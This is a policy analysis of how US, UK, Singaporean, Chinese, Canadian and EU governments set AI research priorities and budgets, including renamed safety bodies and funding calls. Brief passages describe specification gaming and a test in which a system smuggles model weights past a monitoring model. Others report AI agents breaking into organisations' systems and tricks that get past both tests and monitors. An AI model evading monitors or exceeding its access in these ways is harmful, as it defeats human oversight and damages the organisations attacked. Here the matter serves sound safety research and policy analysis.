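The US federal government has published its priorities for AI research since 2016. Under President Obama, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across agencies, issued *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The first Trump administration issued an update under the same title (2019), and the Biden administration issued the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).

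The second Trump administration set out its research policies in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and in annual memos on research priorities. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send these memos to agencies before the agencies draw up their budget requests. The September 2025 memo covered fiscal year 2027 (FY2027). The heads of the two offices signed the next one, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), in July 2026. It covers FY2028, which starts in October 2027.

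### Six documents and six labels

In the table below, "headline" means that the topic appears in the title of a strategy or section. "Sub-topic" means that it is a research need under another heading. "Absent" means that the document does not name it as a subject of AI research. Explainability counts as interpretability.

| Label | 2016 plan | 2019 plan | 2023 plan | Action Plan, July 2025 | FY2027 memo, September 2025 | FY2028 memo, July 2026 |
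|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic (evaluation) | Sub-topic (evaluation) | Sub-topic (robots only) |
| Safety | Headline | Headline | Headline | Absent under that name | Absent | Absent |
| Scalability | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic (measurement methods) | Absent | Absent |
| Privacy | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic (scientific data) | Absent for AI | Absent |
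| Ethics | Headline | Headline | Headline | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Interpretability | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Sub-topic | Headline | Sub-topic | Absent |

The 2016 plan has about 40 pages on AI, while the FY2027 memo has one main paragraph, so a subject's absence from the memo means less. A strategy's position in a plan also means little, since the 2019 plan includes a note that the order of its strategies does not indicate their importance. The table measures how visible each subject was to agencies and applicants.

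Two hypothetical projects illustrate the changes. One team wants to use a language model's internal activity to detect whether the model is lying, and another wants to test whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly. In 2016, 2019 or 2023, both teams could have cited a strategy that covered their subject. In late 2025 the first team could still cite interpretability as a named priority, but the second had nothing to cite. Since July 2026 the first team would have had to present its work as basic computer science, or perhaps as a way of checking the AI systems that run scientific experiments.

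### Ethics and safety as separate strategies

In its 2016 plan, the National Science and Technology Council justified public spending by predicting that industry would invest more and more in AI but underinvest in research whose benefits anyone could use. Of the plan's seven strategies, the third covered the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, and the fourth covered safety and security.

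Most of the safety strategy was about reliability and robustness. Four of its five sub-headings were explainability, users' trust, verification and validation, and defence against attacks. One example in the plan is a NASA program that learns from data how a healthy machine behaves and flags departures from it. NASA developed the program in 2003 because existing methods were inadequate, and used it on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing a version on a military transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. Public money probably made more difference when NASA was developing the method for its own spacecraft than it would have made in tests that paid for themselves so quickly.

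The fifth sub-heading was long-term safety and "value-alignment". It resembles the long-term list by Russell and colleagues, which the plan cites. The Council reasoned that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software. It called for research on monitoring such systems, confining them during evaluation, inferring users' values, and designing value frameworks that provably survive a system's changes to itself.

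Longer-term safety research had entered federal plans within two years of the Puerto Rico conference, although it took up only one paragraph. The ethics strategy also included a proposed design in which a separate monitor judges whether each action of the working AI system is legal and ethical. Researchers now study similar arrangements as AI control.

Donald Trump's first administration kept both strategies. Its stated aims were economic growth, national security and American leadership. The executive order behind the 2019 plan also called for public trust in AI and for protecting civil liberties and privacy, so that the country could realise the technology's full potential. In the plan's covering letter, Michael Kratsios, then a deputy assistant to the president, wrote that federal investment should not needlessly duplicate industry's work.

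New text in the 2019 safety strategy described how researchers had learned to make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it, corrupt the data a system learns from, or reconstruct private training data from a model's answers. The Council acknowledged that solutions "remain elusive".

The 2019 plan also lists programmes that agencies had started since 2016. DARPA was funding work on explainable AI and on resistance to deception, IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research funder) had two programmes on the security of AI systems, and the NSF and Amazon were jointly funding research on fairness. Agencies were therefore funding subjects in both strategies. But the list gives no amounts, and the agencies might have started these programmes even if there had been no plan.

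The Biden administration's 2023 plan gave risk more prominence. It opens by arguing that the country must first manage AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities, and it stresses rights, equity and the public good. The plan expanded the ethics strategy to cover harmful bias in language models, the effects of AI on workplaces, and techniques for analysing personal data without exposing it. It also made a practical case for funding safety, arguing that uncertainty about whether systems were safe would hold back their adoption.

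The 2023 plan mentions "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. It also mentions specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task the target was meant to measure. But it drops the separate heading for long-term safety and its four research directions. In their place, it says that such risks are difficult to quantify and need more research, and elsewhere it calls for better metrics of "goal alignment". The plan gives longer-term safety researchers less specific direction than its predecessors did, although it is more explicit about what could go wrong in the long term.

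### What outside commenters asked for

Officials invited public comments before writing each of the three strategic plans. Nearly 50 people and organisations responded before the 2019 update. According to the official summary, many endorsed the existing approach, and none asked the government to remove a strategy. A significant number wanted more investment in applications, such as medical imaging, manufacturing and weather forecasting. Trustworthy AI, including fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, was another common theme. Many also wanted the government to work more closely with companies, and the Council responded by adding an eighth strategy, on partnerships.

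More than 60 respondents commented before the 2023 update, and most referred to the ethics strategy or the safety strategy. The Biden administration took this as evidence that academia, industry and the public were giving higher priority to safe, transparent and fair systems that respect privacy.

The comments are weak evidence of what the public wanted, because people who answer a government notice are a self-selected group. Respondents also did not have to say what they would cut to pay for their preferences, and those who mentioned ethics were not necessarily asking for more money for it. Still, nothing in the comments supports removing either subject. Kratsios and Vought's 2026 memo contains no comparable summary of outside opinion.

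### Interpretability for defence

The 2025 Action Plan has a section on "breakthroughs" in interpretability, control and robustness. The administration wanted them because developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. The section recommends the DARPA-led programme that became AI Forge, and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. A separate section covers evaluations, which the administration wanted partly to measure reliability in regulated industries.

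By 2025, federal plans had included interpretability for three different purposes. The 2016 plan treated it as part of safety and gave the example of a doctor who needs an explanation to justify a diagnosis. The 2023 plan treated it as part of ethics, meaning that users could make sense of a system's behaviour in context, which would require research on communication as well as computer science. In the 2025 Action Plan, it meant understanding the inner workings of the most advanced models. A psychologist's research on how patients interpret a risk score would fit the 2023 description well but the 2025 one poorly.

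The Action Plan's version is closer to longer-term safety research, even though its purpose is near-term. If researchers could trace why a model recommended a target to a military analyst, they could use the same methods to look for hidden goals in a more capable system. This spillover is plausible, but the plan's justification supports longer-term safety research only to the extent that it also helps the government use AI. It offers little reason to study dangers that would not interfere with any planned use.

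Ethics is no longer a research heading, but the administration still cares about the values that AI systems express. The Action Plan recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk guidelines. It also recommends buying language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Testing models for political bias would have fitted easily into the earlier ethics strategies.

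The FY2027 memo followed two months after the Action Plan. Its areas of emphasis for basic AI research include new AI architectures, more data-efficient methods, "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", and robustness, resilience and security. It lists better ways of measuring reliability and accuracy as an additional priority. The White House said that earlier research spending had been unfocused and "weighed down by woke ideology", and that it was redirecting the money to economic growth, quality of life and national security. This explains the removal of the ethics strategy more directly than the removal of safety, since much of what the 2023 plan covered under safety remained under the names robustness, security and control.

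### AI for science

In the FY2028 memo, Kratsios and Vought made the use of AI in scientific research a central priority. They told agencies to support the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They asked for AI models specialised in fields such as materials and fusion, large scientific datasets, and automated laboratories in which AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results. They did not mention interpretability, controllability or the robustness of AI, and they mentioned reliability only in a passage on robots, which should be capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments".

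Kratsios signed the letter introducing the 2019 plan, which had separate strategies for ethics and safety, so a change of party or personnel cannot fully explain the difference. He and Vought argued in 2026 that the research system had become unbalanced. Industry's share of national research funding had doubled in half a century, while the share of federal money going to the physical sciences and engineering had fallen. They thought the government was better placed than companies to fund research whose benefits were distant, widely shared and hard to turn into profit.

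The memo describes the Genesis Mission as a way to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", but does not ban funding for those subfields. Its passage on AI for science instructs agencies to prioritise work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. The 2016 plan used much the same principle to support research on ethics and safety. The principle is a version of the neglectedness test, and setting priorities with it requires a judgement about what companies will neglect. Kratsios and Vought did not say which AI subfields already had enough private money. An agency could argue that some interpretability research is commercially neglected, as DARPA did for AI Forge, but the memo does not mention interpretability.

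Other parts of the memo could help longer-term safety research. Agencies that want to greatly expand later-stage development must explain why the work would not happen without federal support. Kratsios and Vought also asked agencies to map "the most important and neglected gaps" in their fields. They recommended grants of five years or more for ambitious research, and "fast grants" for exploratory work, with applications of a few pages and decisions in under a month. A team that expected powerful AI systems within two years would have good reason to prefer fast grants. Agencies might also try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject.

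But the memo also favours projects that attract money from companies, charities or other non-federal sources, partly because such money "signals market validation". This preference is in tension with the instruction to fund what industry neglects. A project on faults in commercial chatbots might easily find a company to share the cost, whereas a study of how to correct a system that nobody yet sells would probably need a charity. Agencies that apply the cost-sharing rule strictly could therefore shift spending towards reliability without deciding to.

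### New names for government bodies

The language for federal AI bodies changed even faster than the research priorities. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's main role as "more or less the same". CAISI would still test models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, make voluntary agreements with companies and help develop standards.

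CAISI expanded its testing in May 2026, when it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as ABC Color reported in *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). The administration had previously favoured leaving AI companies alone. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company had not released it to the public. CAISI, whose name no longer included "safety", was taking on more of the work commonly called AI safety, for national security reasons.

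At the end of May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations, would become the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and focus on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The Action Plan had left "safety" out of the consortium's name ten months earlier.

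It is harder to tell whether the consortium's work changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, which cover subjects including testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, the bias and limitations of generative tools, and chemical and biological security. These subjects would also have suited the old name. But NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders have little to compare the new groups with.

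The third name change applied to the whole field. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprinted the full text. The official reason is that the old term no longer adequately describes what the technology can do. Trump had also complained that "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times described the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

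The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, so it would include a spam filter. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Someone searching federal documents for the word could therefore find a sudden increase in late 2026 and wrongly conclude that the government had moved its money to the most advanced systems. The order does not require changes to existing grants and contracts, so the records will contain both old and new terms.

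The legal definition could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one that reflects the technology's growing capabilities. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would not adopt "SI" except for language models near or beyond the threshold of real superintelligence. Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names.

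CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the White House plans to move three senior CAISSI officials closer to the president's staff. The Pentagon renamed its AI office in November and said that existing programmes would "continue uninterrupted". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) also cites Marine Corps guidance that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same.

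In most of these cases, the work seems to have changed little when the name did. Research priorities changed more in two memos that had nothing to do with naming. The FY2027 memo left out ethics, and the FY2028 memo left out interpretability.

### The plan promised in 2025

The Action Plan promised a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, led by OSTP, to guide federal investment. It was meant to prioritise new kinds of AI system and basic advances in interpretability, control and robustness. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. Kratsios and Vought did not mention it in July, though it would have been an obvious document for agencies to consult. In October the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the 2025 Action Plan as its strategy. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that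 OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may refer to the same document.

OSTP did produce other plans. In July it published a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which recommended fully funding the Genesis Mission. In August the White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires by law. The delay to the AI plan might reflect a loss of interest, a shortage of staff or a disagreement about its contents, but no public evidence shows which.

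The delay matters because the Action Plan relied on two main routes for funding research on interpretability, control and robustness: the DARPA programme, which now exists, and the new strategic plan, which would have made these subjects a priority for every agency that funds AI research. The most recent strategic plan is still the one from 2023, and the current administration has rejected its emphasis on equity and managing risk.

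### Priorities without budgets

None of these plans allocates funding. In both the 2016 and 2019 plans, the National Science and Technology Council stated that it was not defining research agendas for individual agencies, which would keep following their own missions and budgets. A strategic plan can also list every worthy subject without choosing among them. The 2023 plan has nine strategies and dozens of sub-topics, but it does not specify what share of the money each should get, or how agencies should divide safety money between reliability and longer-term work.

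The memos have more force, because OMB reviews the agencies' budget requests. In 2026 Kratsios and Vought also told agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more to explain within 90 days how they would adopt the new funding practices. But they asked agencies to follow the research priorities only "as appropriate" and within the totals OMB allows, and Congress can then vote for different spending.

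A subject could rise in the government's research priorities and still receive less money. The FY2027 memo favoured research on interpretability and robustness, much of which would naturally fall to the NSF. But the president's budget request for the same year would have cut the NSF's budget by more than half, as Ray and other Atlantic Council analysts noted in *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*. It would also have cut the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 15 per cent. Interpretability would not necessarily have lost half its funding, because an agency can protect one subject while its total budget falls. AI for science has had firmer backing. The government pledged $5 billion for it in July 2026, even as Kratsios told Congress that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in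 government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

Published priorities may soon carry more weight when agencies choose individual projects. OMB has proposed rules that would require senior political appointees to review every proposal before an agency could fund it, and would let agencies end grants that no longer served their priorities. Ray and colleagues listed these rules among their concerns about the new strategy. If the rules take effect, a researcher could lose an existing grant because her subject is no longer in next year's memo.

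## What other national research agendas put first

Britain's main strategy for AI research came with a budget, unlike the American plans. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, published the strategy on 19 February 2026. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives the total as £1.6 billion between 2026 and 2030, more than UKRI plans to spend on any other area. Little of the strategy concerns longer-term safety, which in Britain is mostly the job of a separate body, the AI Security Institute.

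### UKRI's aims for 2031

UKRI set out six priority areas: developing the technology, using AI in research, skills, innovation and adoption, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. Each has aims for 2031. The first aim is for Britain to lead the world in explainable AI, systems that keep a person involved in decisions, AI agents, edge computing (running AI on local devices rather than in distant data centres) and environmentally sustainable models. Interpretability is therefore the first topic listed. Scalability appears mainly through models that need less energy and can run on smaller machines.

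Reliability and safety come mostly under the fifth area. By 2031 UKRI wants regulated industries to be using validated AI systems that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable, and promises to fund research on assurance, explainability and reducing bias. Privacy comes under the sixth area, as a condition on shared datasets. None of the aims for 2031 mentions alignment. It appears only in the foreword, where Charlotte Deane, who runs UKRI's AI programme, lists it with environmental impact, malicious use and regulation as issues to take into account.

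UKRI did not divide the £1.6 billion among the six areas, though it promised a delivery plan. The two largest sums that ministers named in February, both of which the government had announced before, were up to £137 million for AI-enabled scientific discovery, starting with new medicines, and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge.

Ministers also pointed to RADAR, an AI system that detects faults in railway power lines. RADAR makes the railway more reliable, but funding it is different from funding research on whether RADAR itself can be trusted in a snowstorm. Much of the strategy funds applications like RADAR, so counting it all as reliability research would greatly overstate what Britain spends on that research.

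### Two laboratories and a ceiling of £60 million

The first large investment under the strategy was a Fundamental AI Research Lab, with up to £40 million over six years and computing time worth tens of millions more. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* quotes Kedar Pandya, of UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, who expected the work to "strengthen trust and reliability". Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a government AI ambassador, was to chair the panel judging applications.

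In June 2026 UKRI announced two laboratories instead of one and raised the maximum funding to £60 million. University College London leads SOFAIR, which will build open-source models on new designs. Oxford leads BOLD, which will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computing power. David Barber, the head of SOFAIR, argued that current systems still give inaccurate answers and mostly share similar designs. This is reliability research, but "near-term" is a poor description of it because it could take years to help anyone.

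Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, said Britain needs a different route because it cannot outspend the largest technology companies on data and computing. If either laboratory succeeds, safety researchers may have to redo some of their work, because methods for reading the internals of today's models might not work on a new design.

Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first. UKRI planned to release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026, so in June it had firmly committed £16 million, a little over a quarter of the advertised sum.

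### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the most serious risks from advanced AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, four months before its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

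Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but he also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. Ethics research thus moved to a different part of the British government, whereas the White House dropped it from its research priorities.

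Longer-term safety remained part of the remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and in his letter he warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The interest in security was not new. Sims reported the launch of a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with an initial £8.22 million, before the institute changed its name.

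In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, staff give three considerations for choosing what to study:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse;
- whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver the solution.

The agenda's first consideration resembles the importance test, and its third is close to additionality. Tractability is not on the list, although a team can hardly avoid considering it when planning its work. The agenda applies these considerations to six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

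The work on autonomous systems is the closest to longer-term safety research. To find out whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, researchers built 50 tests of the smaller abilities this would require. In one test, a system has to smuggle out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, while completing a legitimate job and without alerting a second model monitoring it. If a system fails these tests, the result is reassuring only about that system, but repeating them on each new model could show the ability emerging before anyone loses control of a real system.

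The AI Security Institute also lists alignment and control among its research areas. It describes alignment as the question of how reliably AI systems behave as intended, which again overlaps with reliability work. The institute supports the Alignment Project, an international fund that has awarded more than £27 million in grants.

The institute is well funded for a government AI testing body. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, after a £240 million award in 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports about 100 staff and total government backing of £360 million, which may cover a longer period. Both articles put its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year. But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

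### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced about £600 million for AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these sums:

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 |
| Surveillance of biological threats, and medical countermeasures | 65 |
| AI Security Institute (additional) | 120 |
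| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | 70 |
| Investment in British AI companies, and a scheme for buying their research | 120 |
| Chip-design academy | 18 |
| Research on the economic effects of AI | 23 |
| Local partnerships, and a prize for useful AI | 45 |

Two-thirds of this money is for security, including £130 million for cyber defence. Only the £120 million for the institute, less than a fifth of the total, goes to an organisation whose main job is to study AI systems. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend computer networks. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect outbreaks early and speed up vaccine development, which would also be useful against a natural pandemic.

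Such defences limit the damage from dangerous AI without making any AI system safer. There is still a good argument for them. If a terrorist can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, a test in London will not stop him, but a vaccine might save his victims. But each defence covers only one kind of attack, so a vaccine is no help against a system that escapes its developers' control and empties bank accounts.

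The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes up to £300 million in backing for the laboratory. Two-thirds would come from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models, along with access and technical support. Credits are worth less to a researcher than cash because they cannot pay salaries or buy a rival's product. They may also cost the companies much less than their face value.

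The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million for the AI Security Institute would cover or how much of it would go to alignment. If spread evenly over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60 per cent on the budget Mint reported.

The final total was higher, at more than £700 million after the Budget, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from the technology trade body techUK. This included a £60 million "Pathfinder" fund and another £20 million for buying research from British companies. techUK's list omits the £40 million that Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

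### How much the security incidents explain

In the months before the Budget, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, often during tests. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) says that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, one of which had hacked an Australian government website in June. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the British funding in the context of these incidents. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had called a similar attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

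The £40 million unit is plainly a response to these events. The institute's extra £120 million may partly be a response too, since Narayan wanted its staff to help contain such incidents, but the government had already funded the institute generously before the events, and techUK had lobbied for more. Together the two make up roughly a fifth of the enlarged package.

Most of the rest of the package has other origins. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* shows that ministers were already planning the Cyber Shield in the spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. They were worried then about attackers using the model, which would be dangerous even if no agent went rogue. None of the reported break-ins involved biology, and biological weapons had been on the institute's list since at least 2025.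 The chip academy and the money for British companies are industrial policy. Governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but two days was too little time for that to shape the package.

The incidents may have had more effect on the politics of the announcement, by making it easier to defend spending that officials already wanted. They had less effect on the law. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told ITPro that Narayan's plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The lack of an obligation matters for additionality because the break-ins happened when companies failed to contain their own agents. Requiring companies to contain them might prevent more incidents than a public research grant would, and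 the companies would pay for it.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research should cover. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts research by purpose into assessment (measuring the risks), development (building trustworthy systems) and control (monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong). This avoids having to separate near-term from long-term problems.

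An AI agent that pays a company's invoices could need all three. Developers would train it to refuse fraudulent requests, testers would measure how often it pays them anyway, and a monitor would hold suspicious payments for a person to check. The Consensus calls this "defence in depth". Suppose training fails to prevent 10 per cent of dangerous actions, testing misses 10 per cent of those, and the monitor misses 10 per cent of what remains. If the failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through. If the same trick gets past both the tests and the monitor, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

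All three of the Consensus's groups include work on both reliability and longer-term safety. Interpretability, privacy and ethics have no group of their own. Reading a model's internal activity could help people design, test or monitor it, so a separate group for interpretability would have overlapped with the others. The Consensus also identifies research that competitors have reason to share, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

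The Consensus does not rank its three groups of research or allocate money to them, and none of the budgets described here uses those groups. UKRI organised its strategy around the path from research to commercial use, and the Treasury divided its security funding by type of threat. The AI Security Institute's programme overlaps with all three groups, but the institute was already working on them before the meeting in Singapore.

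### Singapore, China, Canada and the European Union

Four other governments made different choices. The table gives one major plan or budget from each.

| Government and document | First emphasis | Treatment of the six labels | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: National AI R&D Plan, January 2026 | Public research, alongside talent and industrial use | "Responsible AI" is a research priority; so is resource efficiency, a part of scalability | More than S$1 billion, 2025–30 |
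| China: State Council opinions on "AI Plus", August 2025 | AI for science, then industry | Interpretability, reliability and ethics appear together under safety, the last of eight supporting measures | No sum stated |
| Canada: federal budget, April 2024 | Computing power | Only safety has its own line of funding | C$2.4 billion, including C$50 million for a safety institute |
| European Union: Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Adoption by industry and public services | Trustworthiness is a general condition on AI, covering most of the labels | About €1 billion |

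Singapore has put money into testing since 2022, when it founded a Digital Trust Centre with S$50 million to develop technologies such as ways of sharing data without exposing it. In 2024 the government made the centre its AI safety institute. The official reasoning, which also opens the Consensus, is that a trusted environment gives people confidence to use AI and leaves more room for innovation. That is a good reason to fund reliability and privacy research, but a weaker one for studying systems that nobody in Singapore is being asked to trust yet.

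The Chinese State Council wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, mainly to raise productivity. Its passage on safety lists "black boxes", hallucination and algorithmic discrimination as risks, which correspond to interpretability, reliability and ethics. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese government could not have changed a name from one to the other as the British government did. A separate governance framework, which Chinese standards officials updated in September 2025, also discusses people losing control of AI. These documents give no research budgets, so nobody can tell from them how much China spends on near-term reliability or longer-term safety research.

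Of Canada's C$2.4 billion, C$2 billion was for computing power and C$50 million, about 2 per cent, was for the safety institute over five years. The government said it wanted to secure the country's advantage in AI and keep jobs and talent at home. Canada was an early centre of deep learning, but its researchers had lacked the computing power to compete with American companies.

The European Commission justified its spending on grounds of competitiveness and technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Its older agenda came from concern for people's rights. In 2019 its expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency and fairness, but did not rank them. Longer-term safety has a small place in the agenda through the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth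 about €9 million for help in assessing advanced models, with loss of control as one of the subjects. This was less than a hundredth of the amount for adoption, though the contracts were meant to help enforce the Act, not to fund a field of research.

### Does national position explain the differences?

A country without leading AI companies has less reason to study how to build the most advanced systems safely, and more reason to study how to use, test or complement systems from abroad. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, made this policy in April 2026. She noted that five companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she wanted Britain to concentrate on a few things it does so well that others could not exclude it. Reid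 (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, similarly describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" because it lags behind the US and China.

CNA compared the October package with Anthropic's operating expenses, which exceeded $12 billion in the previous year, about 14 times the whole package. UKRI's interest in small, efficient models and the institute's testing both look like sensible choices for a country with much less to spend than a large AI company. Singapore's emphasis on trust and resource efficiency also fits that constraint.

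The theory explains the emphasis on adoption less well, because China has leading developers and also puts the use of AI first. The United States in effect does the same, since its latest memo on research priorities gives AI for science the central place. Countries with and without leading companies share this preference, so the lack of one cannot be the cause. Canada is also hard to explain, because the theory would have predicted a niche, but Canada spent most of its money on computing power, which the leaders already have most of.

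A country's position in the AI industry helps explain whether it tests other countries' models, but politics matters too. Britain depends on foreign models, and its institute's budget is about nine times that of its American counterpart, at the exchange rate CNA used. The New York Times traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Canada also depends on foreign models, but gave its own institute less than a tenth as much per year as Britain did. Testing may be a good niche for countries in this position, but that doesn't ensure their governments will fund it.

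Testing is also precarious because it depends on developers sharing their models. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had examined them, according to TechRadar. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that by 12 October the institute was testing new American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain had the staff and the money throughout, but for a few weeks it lacked the models. A funder of this research has to consider whether access will last as well as whether the science is good. Work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, carries less of that risk, although the best of them are some months behind the best closed models.

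One response is to pool effort with countries in the same position. Kendall had named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI security. Its terms, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), cover common standards, more sharing of sensitive information, and regular exchanges on the abilities of new models and how to evaluate them. The two governments will also explore lending each other staff and coordinating their tests. An institute with Canada's budget could gain more from not repeating a test Britain has already run than from a modest increase in funding.

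## How government funding calls select projects

AI Forge in the United States and the Alignment Project in Britain both fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. DARPA presents this research mainly as a way to make AI reliable for national security, while the British organisers present it as preparation for more capable systems.

### Who chose the topics for AI Forge

The AI Action Plan left the details of the programme to DARPA, NSF and CAISI. The three bodies settled many of these details at the January 2026 workshop, where the eight AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA describes the resulting list of research challenges as a consensus among these participants, and says the list also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

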